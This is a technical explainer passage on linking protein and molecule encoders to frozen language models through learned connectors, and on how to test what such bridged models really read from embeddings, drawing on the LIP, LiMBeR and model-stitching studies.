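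Kimi's last injection layer for proteins is number 58 of 61, so the language model has few layers left to process what the connector adds there. That information therefore has to be nearly ready for use. If an answer depended mainly on this last injection, it would be weak evidence that the language model can interpret an embedding.

### Freezing or fine-tuning the language model

Tennenholtz and colleagues first trained their connector alone, then fine-tuned the language model along with it, and found that training needed both stages to converge. Fine-tuning lets the language model adapt to an input unlike anything in its original training, which may be reason enough to do it when building a product.

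One copy of a frozen language model can serve any number of connectors, and adding a new one can't break the old ones. The model's answers to ordinary text don't change, whereas fine-tuning can make them worse, as Golkar and colleagues point out. Training also takes less memory, because the optimiser tracks only the connector's parameters. It is unclear how much freezing the model lowers accuracy. Fine-tuning it reduced accuracy in the Frozen experiments, but the vision network was also being trained in those experiments.

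Fine-tuning makes answers harder to trace because the language model can pick up facts from the training text. Tennenholtz and colleagues gave a large language model the titles of films and had it write summaries, reviews and comparisons. They then trained a system to produce these texts from the films' embeddings. During the second stage, the language model's parameters could store what happens in a film, and the embedding would only have to identify the film. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned on protein annotations could store the fact that members of a certain protein family bind DNA. If the tester later compares the bridged model with the original language model, facts learned during fine-tuning will look like information from the encoder. The fair comparison is with the fine-tuned language model, asked the same questions without an embedding.

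Freezing the language model doesn't remove this problem, because the connector's parameters can also store links between families and answers. Training can also change the language model's behaviour through vectors that carry no information about the object. Zhuang and colleagues measured this effect on a task of labelling emotions in ordinary text. The language model got 55.2% right when shown a few worked examples. With a soft prompt trained for the task, and identical for every text, it got 74.2% right while still frozen. In a bridged model, any learned constant in the slot can have a similar effect. It can't rank one protein above another by itself, but it can teach the language model how to handle the question.

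### How the LIP connectors were made

Golkar and colleagues attached three protein encoders and three molecule encoders to three language models: Google's Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kimi has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The protein encoders take amino-acid sequences. Of the molecule encoders, MoLFormer and ChemFM take molecules written as strings of characters, and Uni-Mol2 takes the positions of the atoms in space. The embedding's length and Kimi's width determine the values in the last column of the table.

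| Encoder | Layers and vectors used | Length of embedding | Parameters in six linear maps to Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Layers 16 and 20, averaged | 3,072 | 132 million |
| ESM-C 600M | Layers 33 and 36, averaged | 2,304 | 99 million |
| PGLM-1B | Layer 24, averaged | 2,048 | 88 million |
| MoLFormer-c3 | Layer 9, averaged; layer 12, end marker | 1,536 | 66 million |
| Uni-Mol2 1.1B | Layer 23, summary token and average | 3,072 | 132 million |
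| ChemFM-1B | Layer 17, last token and average | 4,096 | 176 million |

**Alignment.** The first stage uses no questions. For each training object, Golkar and colleagues gave the language model a prompt with a description of the object followed by its name, and recorded the internal state at the name. For proteins they averaged the states of all the name's tokens, and for molecules they took the last one. Call this state tᵢ for object i, and call the object's rescaled embedding zᵢ. They then fitted a linear map from one to the other by ridge regression, which minimises

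Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − Wzᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual state. The second penalises large weights, so that the map doesn't fit accidents of the training set. They tried 28 values of λ between 1 and 10⁹ and chose among them by cross-validation. For a given λ the solution is a formula,

W = TᵀZ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹,

where the rows of Z are the zᵢ, the rows of T are the tᵢ minus their mean, and I is the identity matrix. The constant b is the mean of the tᵢ. Each candidate layer gets its own map. In Gemma the target is the state at the layer where the map will write. For Kimi's earliest layers they used targets from further up, so the protein map for layer 7 aims at states from layer 13.

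States taken from names worked better as targets than states taken from descriptions in a test with 200 held-out proteins. The name states can still carry facts from the description, because the description comes before the name in the prompt. So the fitting can already teach the map which embeddings go with which annotations, even though it uses no yes-or-no labels. It may also encourage the language model to treat the slot as a name, which makes later answers harder to interpret.

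**Choosing the layers.** Golkar and colleagues next tested each aligned map alone, one layer at a time, on objects left out of the fitting. The protein tests used five yes-or-no questions, on RNA binding, regulation of transcription, hydrolase activity (cutting molecules with the help of water), association with membranes, and membership of the bacterial group Pseudomonadota. The molecule tests used five different questions. The mean AUROC at each layer gives a curve for each encoder. The researchers added a reference curve by injecting the language model's own name states, took the highest value at each layer, and picked six layers near the peaks but spread over the depth of the model. All three encoders in a domain use the same six layers.

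Three of the ten questions, on Pseudomonadota and on molecules' drug roles and net charge, belong to categories withheld from the later training. A choice of six layers can't store much information about these categories, but they were not kept entirely out of the procedure.

**Mixing.** At each chosen layer the connector blends δ = Wz + b into the slot by this rule:

u = (1 − α) h/‖h‖ + α δ/‖δ‖

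h ← ‖h‖ · u/‖u‖

Here h is the slot's state as it enters the layer, and ‖h‖ is its length. Dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the result turns from the direction of h towards that of δ. The second line rescales the mixture to the length of h. With α = 0 the slot is unchanged, and with α = 1 it points along δ.

Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, δ = (10, 0), and α = 0.5. The two directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), so u = (0.8, 0.4). Rescaling u to length 5 gives about (4.47, 2.24). The result would be the same if δ were (1000, 0). The connector therefore can't dominate the slot by writing a longer vector, and the next layer receives a state of the same length as h.

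Each layer has its own α, which is adjusted during training. Its starting value is the layer's AUROC from the earlier scan minus 0.5, divided by the same quantity for the best layer, and limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. If the best layer scored 0.80, a layer that scored 0.70 would start at 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

**Training on answers.** The last stage puts the connector's output into prompts with questions and known answers. The loss is a weighted average of −log p over the tokens of the right answer, where p is the probability the language model assigns to each token. Words that become easier to predict once the object's name is known get more weight, and connecting words get less. This concentrates training on facts about the particular object, though it may also reward the connector for conveying which object it is. Training adjusts the maps, their constants, the mixing weights and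 the slot's learned starting vector.

For proteins, 40% of the examples asked for text about one protein, 20% were yes-or-no questions, 20% compared several proteins and 20% concerned mutations. Molecules had no mutation questions, so their mix was 50% text, 25% yes-or-no and 25% comparisons. Each connector was trained for 2,000 updates of about 85 examples. The total of about 170,000 examples is smaller than the training pool of 184,000 proteins, so the connector had little opportunity to memorise individual proteins by repetition, though it had plenty to learn which protein families go with which annotations.

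Training one connector took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor for Gemma 3 4B and four hours on one H200 for Gemma 3 12B. For Kimi it took twelve hours on eight H200s, or 96 processor-hours. Training all eighteen connectors took roughly 620 processor-hours, not counting the alignment and the choice of layers, which took tens of minutes for Gemma and a few hours for Kimi. By comparison, Park and colleagues give BLIP-2's training time as nine days on sixteen older processors, or about 3,500 processor-hours, to train 188 million parameters. Flamingo took fifteen days on 1,535 of Google's TPU chips to train 10.2 billion parameters.

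### Which design choices made a difference

To compare places for the connector to write its output, Golkar and colleagues attached MIMIC and ChemFM-1B to Gemma 3 12B in four ways. For both models, results were worst with one vector at the input, better with one vector at the best single inner layer, better still with six vectors at the input, and best with one position written to at six layers. The last two designs have the same number of connector parameters, so the advantage of deep injection doesn't come from a larger connector. Deep injection also takes less compute to run, since the language model has five fewer positions to process.

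The result supports deep injection, but it comes from two encoders and one language model. The error bars come from resampling the test objects, so they don't capture variation between training runs. The six layers may also have had a small advantage, because they were chosen for their scores on similar questions in the earlier scan.

A further experiment tested larger connectors between Kimi and ESM-C 6B, a bigger version of the protein encoder. The average AUROC over trained and untrained kinds of question was about 0.89 for one token with linear maps, 0.90 for four tokens with linear maps, and 0.92 for four tokens with MLPs. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore fell from 11% to 8%. Replacing the MLPs with transformer blocks, which use attention to combine their inputs, brought no clear improvement. After 2,000 updates their attention was still spread fairly evenly, so they may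 have needed longer training.

Most of the gain came from the nonlinear maps, not the extra tokens. The MLPs may have extracted information that the embedding held in a form no linear map could use, or they may have written vectors that suited Kimi better. A nonlinear probe on the same embeddings would help distinguish these explanations. If it beat a linear probe by a similar margin, the first would become more likely. Golkar and colleagues also found that connectors matched probes on trained questions, but they compared the four-token MLP connector with linear probes, so the bridged model had more computing power for extracting the answer.

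The larger connector is the better choice when answer quality matters most, but one token with linear maps is a better starting point for testing what the encoder contains. Its AUROC was only about 0.03 lower in this experiment, and such a simple connector is much less able to compute the answer itself.

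## What it shows when a simple map is enough

A linear connector can compute very little by itself, so when one works, its success depends mostly on the two models it joins. Some researchers also argue that if a single linear map is enough for a language model to describe images, the vision model and the language model must already organise their content in much the same way, so the map only has to line it up. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. Their linear map worked, but research on stitched vision networks casts doubt on whether a working map shows that two models are similar.

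### One linear layer between a vision model and GPT-J

The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained only on text. Merullo and colleagues froze GPT-J and the vision encoder and trained only a linear layer between them, which turned the encoder's vectors into a soft prompt. They named this set-up LiMBeR. They trained the layer on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, to raise the probability that GPT-J assigned to the right caption. Training ran for 15,000 updates of 2,048 images each, or about ten passes through the collection.

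They compared three encoders trained with different amounts of language. BEiT learned to predict hidden parts of images, without any words or labels. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort images into named classes, which exposed it to language indirectly. CLIP learned to match images with captions. As baselines, they attached encoders with random weights and ran GPT-J "blind", with no image. They also trained their own copy of MAGMA, an earlier system that adjusts the CLIP encoder and adds trained layers inside GPT-J.

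The table gives their main results, with CIDEr scores for captions on two sets of photographs, COCO and NoCaps. For the VQAv2 questions, the prompt contained either no worked examples or four.

| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | NoCaps captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2, no examples | VQAv2, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind GPT-J) | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | 4.8 | 5.0 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
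| BEiT, random weights | 5.2 | 4.4 | – | – |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 18.9 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 43.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| BEiT, fine-tuned to classify images | 51.0 | 45.3 | – | – |
| CLIP in MAGMA, both models adjusted | 47.5 | 38.7 | 24.6% | 41.5% |

On captions, every trained encoder did far better than the random ones, and adjusting both large models brought no consistent benefit. Scores rose with the amount of language in the encoder's training. The three encoders also differ in architecture and in the number of vectors they supply (196 for BEiT, 144 for CLIP and only 2 for NF-ResNet50), which could also affect their scores. Comparing the ordinary BEiT with the fine-tuned one avoids this problem because they share an architecture, and learning to classify images more than doubled BEiT's caption scores.

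These scores also depend on the training objective. Park and colleagues later trained a linear layer between the same two models with a different objective and scored much higher on COCO. So a linear connector's score is a poor measure of how similar two models are.

With four examples in the prompt, BEiT did worse on VQAv2 than the blind model, which was given no image, but the results varied a lot by question type. On questions that began "What sport is", the blind model got 22% right, BEiT 37% and CLIP 68%. On "How many" questions, the figures were 34%, 19% and 23%. BEiT's vectors did give GPT-J some information about the image, but the soft prompt probably also disrupted answers that GPT-J could often guess correctly. With no examples, the random NF-ResNet50 beat the blind model by almost five points, so an encoder can produce a gain of that size without having learned anything.

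### Properties transferred better than names

To find out what kind of information reached the language model, Merullo and colleagues generated captions for 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. CLIP's captions were correct 59% of the time, NF-ResNet50's 43%, BEiT's 13% and the random encoder's 0.4%. BEiT's captions named 85% of the horses and 77% of the zebras, but none of the hamsters, raccoons or giant pandas.

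They then looked at the mistakes in the captions. The dataset lists 85 properties for the animals, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle. For each animal, they found the other animal that the captions most often confused it with and measured how much the two animals' properties overlapped. The average overlap was 0.62 for BEiT, 0.68 for NF-ResNet50 and 0.59 for CLIP. They concluded that all three encoders transfer visual properties about equally well, whereas category names transfer well only if the encoder's training involved language.

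The first half of this conclusion is a little too strong. They also measured how close the wrong animal was to the right one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. BEiT scored 0.80, but picking animals at random gave 0.76, so this measure could hardly separate the encoders. Another measure compared the properties of all the animals mentioned, including correct ones, with those of the animal in the photograph. It gave 0.71 for random picks, 0.74 for the random encoder, 0.89 for BEiT, 0.96 for NF-ResNet50 and 0.98 for CLIP. BEiT clearly conveys visual properties, but it matches NF-ResNet50 and CLIP only when the comparison leaves out the animals they name correctly.

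Near misses, such as a caption that calls a squirrel a rabbit, are also weaker evidence about GPT-J than they seem. BEiT gives similar vectors to animals that look alike or live in similar places, and a linear map turns similar vectors into similar soft prompts. The mistake could therefore come entirely from the similarity of BEiT's vectors, regardless of how GPT-J represents the two animals.

Merullo and colleagues raise another problem, which they call "LM runoff". If the soft prompt conveys only a beach, GPT-J may write "the beach" and continue with "building a sandcastle" because those words often go together in text. The caption then seems to show that the prompt conveyed the sandcastle too. They consider the effect limited, and it can't explain how the first relevant word got into the caption. But it makes it hard to tell how much of a good caption comes from the image.

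One of their own tests doesn't support the idea that the models are organised similarly. They took captioned photographs of ten kinds of animal and calculated how similar each pair of items was, first in the image encoders and then in GPT-J. If the models organised animals alike, pairs that are close in one should be close in the other. The correlation between GPT-J and the image encoders was very low, and these correlations were not related to how well each encoder transferred. The measure may be too crude, since it represented each caption by a single vector, but a linear map can evidently succeed without this kind of similarity.

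### Right answers from abnormal internal states

There are two ways to fit a map between networks. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, called them direct matching and task-loss matching. Let the rows of A be the first network's vectors for a set of inputs, and the rows of B the second network's vectors for the same inputs. Direct matching looks for the matrix M that minimises

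‖AM − B‖,

and the solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. Task-loss matching ignores B. It trains M until the joined network gives the right final answers, whatever internal states this takes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both on pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Task-loss matching kept almost all the accuracy on one architecture, while direct matching worked at many layers but collapsed at several others.

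LiMBeR used task-loss matching. Nothing in its training required the soft prompts to resemble anything GPT-J computes from text.

Hernandez and colleagues stitched together mismatched layers, and even stitches from a late layer to an early one reached an accuracy near 90%, while stitches to and from untrained networks mostly failed. To test whether the successful stitches were producing artificial states, they trained a second set to reproduce the receiving network's normal states. The ordinary stitches' outputs were usually further from those states, but not by the margin they had predicted.

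Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much clearer evidence of artificial states. They trained ten small ResNets and ten small vision transformers, then tested whether each layer was most similar to itself, as it should be. They connected the layers within each network to one another and used accuracy as the measure of similarity. Direct matching identified the correct layer every time, while task-loss matching did so 64% of the time in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers. Many layer pairs had nearly perfect accuracy, so tiny differences may have determined some of these results, but a measure that can't distinguish a layer from distant layers in the same network is not measuring similarity.

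For each layer, they then trained a detector to distinguish the states that ordinary test images produce from those that unrelated images produce, and applied it to the output of the stitches. After task-loss matching, the detector could usually separate stitched states from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network classified images very well. This sometimes happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and training started from a map that changed nothing. After direct matching, stitched networks with high accuracy also had normal-looking states.

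This matters for the LIP connectors, which start from a form of direct matching and then train on answers. Balogh and Jelasity's stitches went through the same two stages, and the second stage still pushed the states out of their normal range. The LIP mixing rule keeps the length of the language model's state normal, but the state can still point in an unusual direction. The aligned maps from the first stage therefore give better evidence of whether the models are alike than the finished connectors do.

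### Direct matching as a remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing vectors and comparing behaviour, but their results support this better for ResNets than for vision transformers. They tested whether each method could find the corresponding layer in a second network with different starting weights. When they judged similarity by accuracy, direct matching succeeded 66% of the time for ResNets and task-loss matching 35%. For vision transformers, the figures were 12% and 10%, and guessing among twelve layers would give 8%. Current language models are also transformers, but they are far larger and trained on different data, so it is unclear how well direct matching would work for them.

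A close match at the seam also doesn't guarantee a close match in later layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large vision models with different training. Direct matching made the stitched states very close to the normal ones, but the receiving model's later layers amplified the remaining difference, especially when the seam was near the input. Mai and colleagues got better results by training the stitch to reproduce the receiving model's final vectors.

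A failed stitch can make two models look less compatible than they are. When Mai and colleagues connected DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2 and trained the stitch on the task alone, accuracy was only 25.1%. Training the same stitch first to match the final vectors raised accuracy to 51.7%, so the first attempt had failed because training got stuck. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching is still good evidence when it fails, since a method free to use artificial states should succeed if anything can, but this result shows that it can fail even when a better stitch exists. Training could also get stuck for a connector that is trained through all the frozen layers of a language model.

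Even direct matching can mislead if two models solve a task in different ways. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together networks with very different biases. They also stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers. Even random noise could be stitched in, as long as it formed clusters.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) studied a simple case of such a difference. One network was trained on images in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class, and a second on ordinary images. The first learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. When its deep layers were stitched to the second network, the combined network's predictions still agreed closely with the second network's, under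 both direct matching and task-loss matching.

Their remedy uses inputs that the first network can't tell apart. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network f gives it almost the same vector as x. In symbols, they look for an x′ that makes

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

very small. They fit the stitch on these noise-like images, using the second network's own responses to x′ as targets, and then test it on normal images. If both networks ignore the same details, the second network should respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch should work. If they rely on different details, its responses to x′ are of no use for real images. With this method, agreement in the pixel example fell to chance.

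Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no independent standard of true similarity to check against. Their method is also hard to apply to bridged models, because it needs the second network's response to the same input and GPT-J can't take in an image. Direct matching has a similar problem, which the LIP study solved by using the language model's states for a protein's name. This means the protein is matched to text that someone chose to stand for it.

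### What a linear map can do to an embedding

Despite these objections, a linear map has a limitation that makes its success informative. Suppose a weighted sum u · v of the connector's output separates DNA-binding proteins from the rest. Since v = We + b,

u · v = (Wᵀu) · e + u · b.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. So any distinction that is linearly readable in the output was already linearly readable in the embedding, and the connector can't have created it. Two proteins with the same embedding also get the same output.

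The language model's layers are nonlinear, however, and may combine features in ways that no single weighted sum could. A linear probe trained on the same embeddings can test whether a distinction is available without those layers. Merullo and colleagues trained such probes on CC3M images and found that if a probe could identify a kind of object, GPT-J could generally name it too. This is good evidence that the distinctions behind the captions were linearly available in the image embeddings.

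But a linear map can still change an embedding a lot by selecting some components and rescaling them. Suppose binders have the embedding (8, 0.1) and non-binders (8, −0.1). A map that drops the first number and multiplies the second by 50 gives 5 and −5. Binding made only a small difference to the original embedding, one the encoder's later layers might well ignore, but after the map it is the only information the language model receives.

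It can also relabel. Suppose the embeddings of K kinds of animal form tight clusters around the centres c₁, …, c_K, and no centre is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any choice of vectors v₁, …, v_K, some matrix W satisfies

Wcₖ = vₖ for every k.

Such a map could send elephants to the vector that makes GPT-J write "elephant" or, just as easily, to the one for "teapot". How the language model arranges its concepts makes no difference, which probably explains why clustered noise can be stitched into an image classifier. Embeddings of 3,072 numbers have room for up to 3,072 such centres. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, report a related objection to treating representations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear map connects them. If the vectors have more dimensions than there are objects, practically any two sets of vectors pass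 that test.

Theoretical work supports this. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from how well two representations align, so similar models should be easy to stitch. It doesn't show that easily stitched models must be similar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that training a stitch on a task's labels minimises the usable information about those labels that the second representation has and the first lacks. A successful stitch therefore supports a conclusion about those labels, not about everything else the two models represent.

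If a linear connector gives correct answers about new objects, a tester can conclude that the embedding distinguishes the relevant cases. If a linear probe also separates those cases, the tester can conclude that the distinction is linearly available. These results don't show that the encoder and the language model share a concept of DNA binding, or that the encoder uses the distinction.

The best argument for shared organisation in LiMBeR is the number of things its captions describe. When there are more categories than dimensions, a linear map cannot send each category to an arbitrary target, so it has to use regularities that hold in both models. Three million captions may well name more than 3,072 things, but nobody has shown how many of them the map handles correctly. The animal results suggest that it gets many wrong, at least for BEiT.

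A tester could measure the role of organisation more directly by randomly reassigning the category names before training, so that every elephant image is labelled "teapot", for example. This resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. The training text should contain only the name, because GPT-J would assign a low probability to a caption about a teapot crossing the savanna for reasons unrelated to the map. If the connector learns the scrambled names as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is not evidence of a shared arrangement. Leaving some categories out of training is an even harder test, because a map that has only memorised targets for the other categories would not be expected to work on the omitted ones.

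## Choosing questions whose answers the connector has not been taught

If the training data contain the answers to a question, a connector can learn to produce those answers by itself. Its score on new proteins then shows how well the connector classifies, and the language model does little more than print "Yes" or "No". To find out whether a bridged model can do more, a tester needs questions that were not in the training data and whose answers did not appear there incidentally. Such questions are hard to find because biological labels overlap and databases often record the same fact in several places.

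### How a connector becomes a classifier

Suppose a tester trains a linear connector on a single question, "Does this protein bind DNA?" Every prompt is the same except for the injected vector v = We + b, so the score log p(Yes) − log p(No) depends only on v. Call it F(v). Choose a starting vector v₀ and a short vector d such that F rises as v moves from v₀ along d. Then take the weights w and the constant c of a linear probe for DNA binding, and set

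W = d wᵀ and b = v₀ + c d.

The connector's output is now

v = v₀ + (w · e + c) d.

The number in brackets is the probe's score. The higher it is, the further v moves along d, and the more likely the language model is to answer Yes. The bridged model therefore ranks the proteins exactly as the probe does and gets the same AUROC, with the language model only converting the score into a word.

Training on labelled answers pushes the connector towards this kind of solution. If g is the gradient of F at v₀, then for small changes in v

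F(v) ≈ (Wᵀg) · e + constant.

If we count only the words Yes and No, the loss is −log σ(F) when the right answer is Yes and −log σ(−F) when it is No. This is the loss of logistic regression with weights Wᵀg, and the language model contributes only the fixed vector g. The LIP mixing rule, which ignores the length of the connector's output, doesn't prevent this, because the direction of v₀ + t d still changes steadily with t unless d is parallel to v₀.

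Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. With K questions, each prompt has its own gradient gₖ. As long as no gₖ is a weighted sum of the others, some W satisfies Wᵀgₖ = wₖ for every k. The connector can then hold K classifiers, and the language model only has to select the one that matches the question. Kimi's internal vectors have 7,168 numbers, so the connector can hold thousands of classifiers.

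A question the connector was not trained on has its own gradient g′. If g′ is close to a weighted sum a₁g₁ + … + a_K g_K, the answer will be close to the one given by the same mixture of trained classifiers, a₁w₁ + … + a_K w_K. For example, a bridged model could decide whether a protein comes from a eukaryote (an organism whose cells have a nucleus) by combining trained answers about the nucleus and the mitochondria. The language model would contribute the knowledge that these structures belong to eukaryotes, but a correct answer wouldn't show that the embedding records ancestry separately from location.

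A single vector can hold more than enough information to determine a language model's answer. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised one input vector for each of many texts until a frozen language model reproduced the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words that the model could not have guessed from context. For the random texts, the vector supplied about 4,500 bits on average, whereas a yes-or-no answer requires only one bit. A connector computes its vectors from embeddings, so it won't necessarily learn to do anything like this. But connectors do learn a lot about their tasks. *Projector Is All You Train* (2026) reports that for classifying three-dimensional shapes, training only the connector was consistently competitive with fine-tuning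 the language model as well.

In some published systems, the language model added nothing measurable. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three forecasting systems built around language models, removed the language model or replaced it with one small untrained layer, and trained the simplified systems. Time-LLM, which keeps its language model frozen, was beaten by at least one of its three simplified versions in all 26 comparisons (13 datasets, two measures of error). Taking the best of three favors the simplified versions, but deleting the language model alone gave a lower error in 16 of the 26. These systems output numbers through a trained final layer, so the result doesn't directly apply to questions in words.

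The same check can also provide evidence that the language model contributes. *LM4LV* (2024) describes a system that passes image features through a frozen language model to remove noise from pictures. When the researchers removed the language model and trained a linear layer to do the job alone, the pictures came out badly. For a yes-or-no question about a protein, the equivalent check is to fit a linear probe to the same embeddings. If the probe does as well as the bridged model, the score gives no evidence that the language model contributed anything beyond the word "yes" or "no".

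### Separating objects by similarity

The test objects should not be close relatives of the training objects, and a random split does not ensure this. Ainnocence's *AINN-P1*, a press release for the company's own protein model, gives an example. The task was to predict how well cells produce various antibodies, and antibodies from the same drug-discovery programme are often close relatives. When the company held out whole programmes, a classifier on ESM2 embeddings had an AUROC of 0.660, which was 0.222 lower than with a random split. The exact size of the drop deserves little weight, because the data are proprietary and ESM2 is the competitor in this comparison.

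Golkar and colleagues used MMseqs2, a program that searches for similar sequences, to separate their training and test proteins. No test protein could match a training protein. Two proteins counted as a match if they had at least 30% sequence identity and 80% coverage, and if the match was one that would seldom arise by chance. Identity is the share of aligned positions at which the two proteins have the same amino acid, and coverage is the share of each chain that the alignment spans.

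Under the coverage rule, two long proteins can contain nearly identical DNA-binding segments and still count as unrelated if the segment makes up less than 80% of either chain. A connector that has learned to recognise the segment will then do well on the test protein. This is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of how well the connector handles unfamiliar segments.

For molecules, they used a fingerprint called ECFP4, which records the groups of atoms found within two bonds of each atom. If A and B are the sets of groups in two molecules, their Tanimoto similarity is

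T = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two molecules have 40 and 50 groups and share 30 of them, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. Golkar and colleagues first grouped related forms of the same chemical, then used 0.5 as the threshold for keeping molecules on the same side of the split. For both proteins and molecules, the rule covered every object in a training prompt, including those that appeared only as worked examples or in comparisons.

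However, these rules apply only to the connector's training. Golkar and colleagues don't know how far the test objects overlap with the data used to train the encoders and language models. ESM-C may have processed a test protein's sequence many times, and Kimi may have processed articles about it. A good score on "unseen" proteins means that the connector generalised, but the two large models may not do as well on a newly discovered protein.

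### Reserving questions and checking for leaked answers

Even when the training and test objects are perfectly separated, the connector can still act as a classifier, because the test uses the same questions it was trained on. The remedy is to leave whole kinds of question out of the training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests language models trained to answer questions about another language model's internal vectors on seven classification tasks left out of their training.

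The LIP connectors for proteins were trained on function, family, location in the cell, catalytic activity and the effects of mutations, among other things. Golkar and colleagues reserved for testing questions about lineage (the group of organisms a protein comes from), length, and certain chemical modifications, metal partners and structural segments. For molecules, the training covered definitions, structural classes and roles that describe a mechanism. The test questions concerned formula, mass, charge, the elements present, and roles such as drug or metabolite. The chemical database arranges roles in a hierarchy, which Golkar and colleagues used to divide the roles between training and test. Otherwise, the connector could infer the answer to a test question from a trained role one level below it.

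Leaving a question out doesn't remove its answer from the rest of the training material. A protein's written description might mention magnesium, for example, though no training question asks about it. Golkar and colleagues filtered the descriptions to reduce such leaks and then estimated what remained:

1. They searched the descriptions of objects that have the property for words that reveal it. They searched only about as much text as the training used, roughly 200 characters for proteins and 48 tokens for molecules.
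2. They weighted each hit by how often the training procedure would draw that object and that piece of text, counting repeats.
3. They expressed the total as a share of all training examples.

A question counted as zero-shot, meaning untrained, only if this exposure was below 0.1%. A few questions with exposure of up to 0.32% are starred in the charts. Training used about 170,000 examples, so 0.1% is about 170 examples and 0.32% about 540. Exposure below 0.1% is best read as little teaching rather than none. Although 170 examples is very little text for a language model, a linear classifier can learn something useful from 170 labelled positives, especially if the property is rare.

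The estimate also leaves out text about mutations, answers that compare several objects, and worked examples, and a word search can't catch everything a description implies. For example, a description that places a protein in a chloroplast implies a plant or an alga without naming either. Location was one of the trained subjects, so the training text may have partly answered questions about lineage in this way thousands of times.

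Reserved wordings test for a smaller problem, that the connector works only with the exact phrases used in training. Golkar and colleagues asked the same questions about the same proteins in trained and in reserved wordings. They measured how much harder the right answer became to predict when they swapped in another protein's embedding. For all three protein connectors, the confidence interval for the difference between the wordings included zero, so they detected no loss from using reserved wordings. A classifier for DNA binding would also pass this test if the language model recognised both wordings as the same question.

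### Results on trained and untrained questions

The table gives the published AUROCs with Kimi K2.6. Each range covers the three encoders in that domain. The single figure in the third row comes from the larger ESM-C 6B with a four-token MLP connector.

| Question about unseen objects | Trained? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins, average over trained questions | Yes | 0.92–0.93 |
| Molecules, average over trained questions | Yes | 0.87–0.93 |
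| Proteins, average over new questions (larger connector) | No | 0.88 |
| Is the molecule's mass above 329 daltons? | No | 0.89–0.93 |
| Does the molecule have a given drug role? | No | 0.65–0.72 |
| Does the molecule have a given metabolite role? | No | 0.45–0.57 |

For proteins, the new questions covered lineage, magnesium binding, coiled-coil segments, acetylation (a common chemical modification) and whether the chain has more than 320 amino acids. All three standard connectors did well on these, scoring highest on lineage or length. These results are hard to explain if the connector is only a set of separate classifiers for the trained questions. Kimi's answers followed length even though the connector had not been trained to push the answer towards Yes for long proteins.

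Lineage is a less convincing test than length, because the trained questions on location and the names of protein families both carry information about lineage. The lineage questions also overlap. Pseudomonadota are bacteria, so a model that recognises one group gets partial credit on the question about the other, and an average that weights the questions equally counts much of the same success twice.

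Of the new molecule questions, the connectors did best on mass, about as well as on questions they had trained on. The threshold of 329 daltons is the median mass in the original training set, so the question splits the molecules roughly in half. Mass follows directly from a molecule's atoms, and large molecules differ from small ones in many ways that an embedding is likely to reflect.

Whether a substance is a drug depends partly on what people have chosen to use it for, while whether it is a metabolite depends on the chemistry of living things. Kimi's accuracy on metabolite questions was close to chance, and the score alone doesn't show whether the encoder, the connector or Kimi caused the errors. Even the drug scores may be slightly too high, because the injection layers were chosen partly using a drug-role question.

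### When training on answers makes other answers worse

The alignment stage only fits embeddings to the language model's states for names, so the connectors have not yet trained on any answers when it ends. At that point, Golkar and colleagues asked them both the questions later used in training and the reserved questions, and got useful answers to many of them. Comparing this early version with the finished connector shows what answer training added.

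For proteins, it improved results on every group of questions shown, trained and untrained, with all three language models. For molecules, it generally improved results on the trained questions but worsened them on most of the untrained ones. Results on mass improved with Kimi but not with either Gemma model.

Golkar and colleagues suggest that training can either improve access to the embedding in general or improve access to the trained properties while reducing access to the rest. The mixing rule may contribute to the second effect because it keeps only the direction of the connector's output. If training strengthens the components that carry trained properties, the other components become a smaller part of the mixture.

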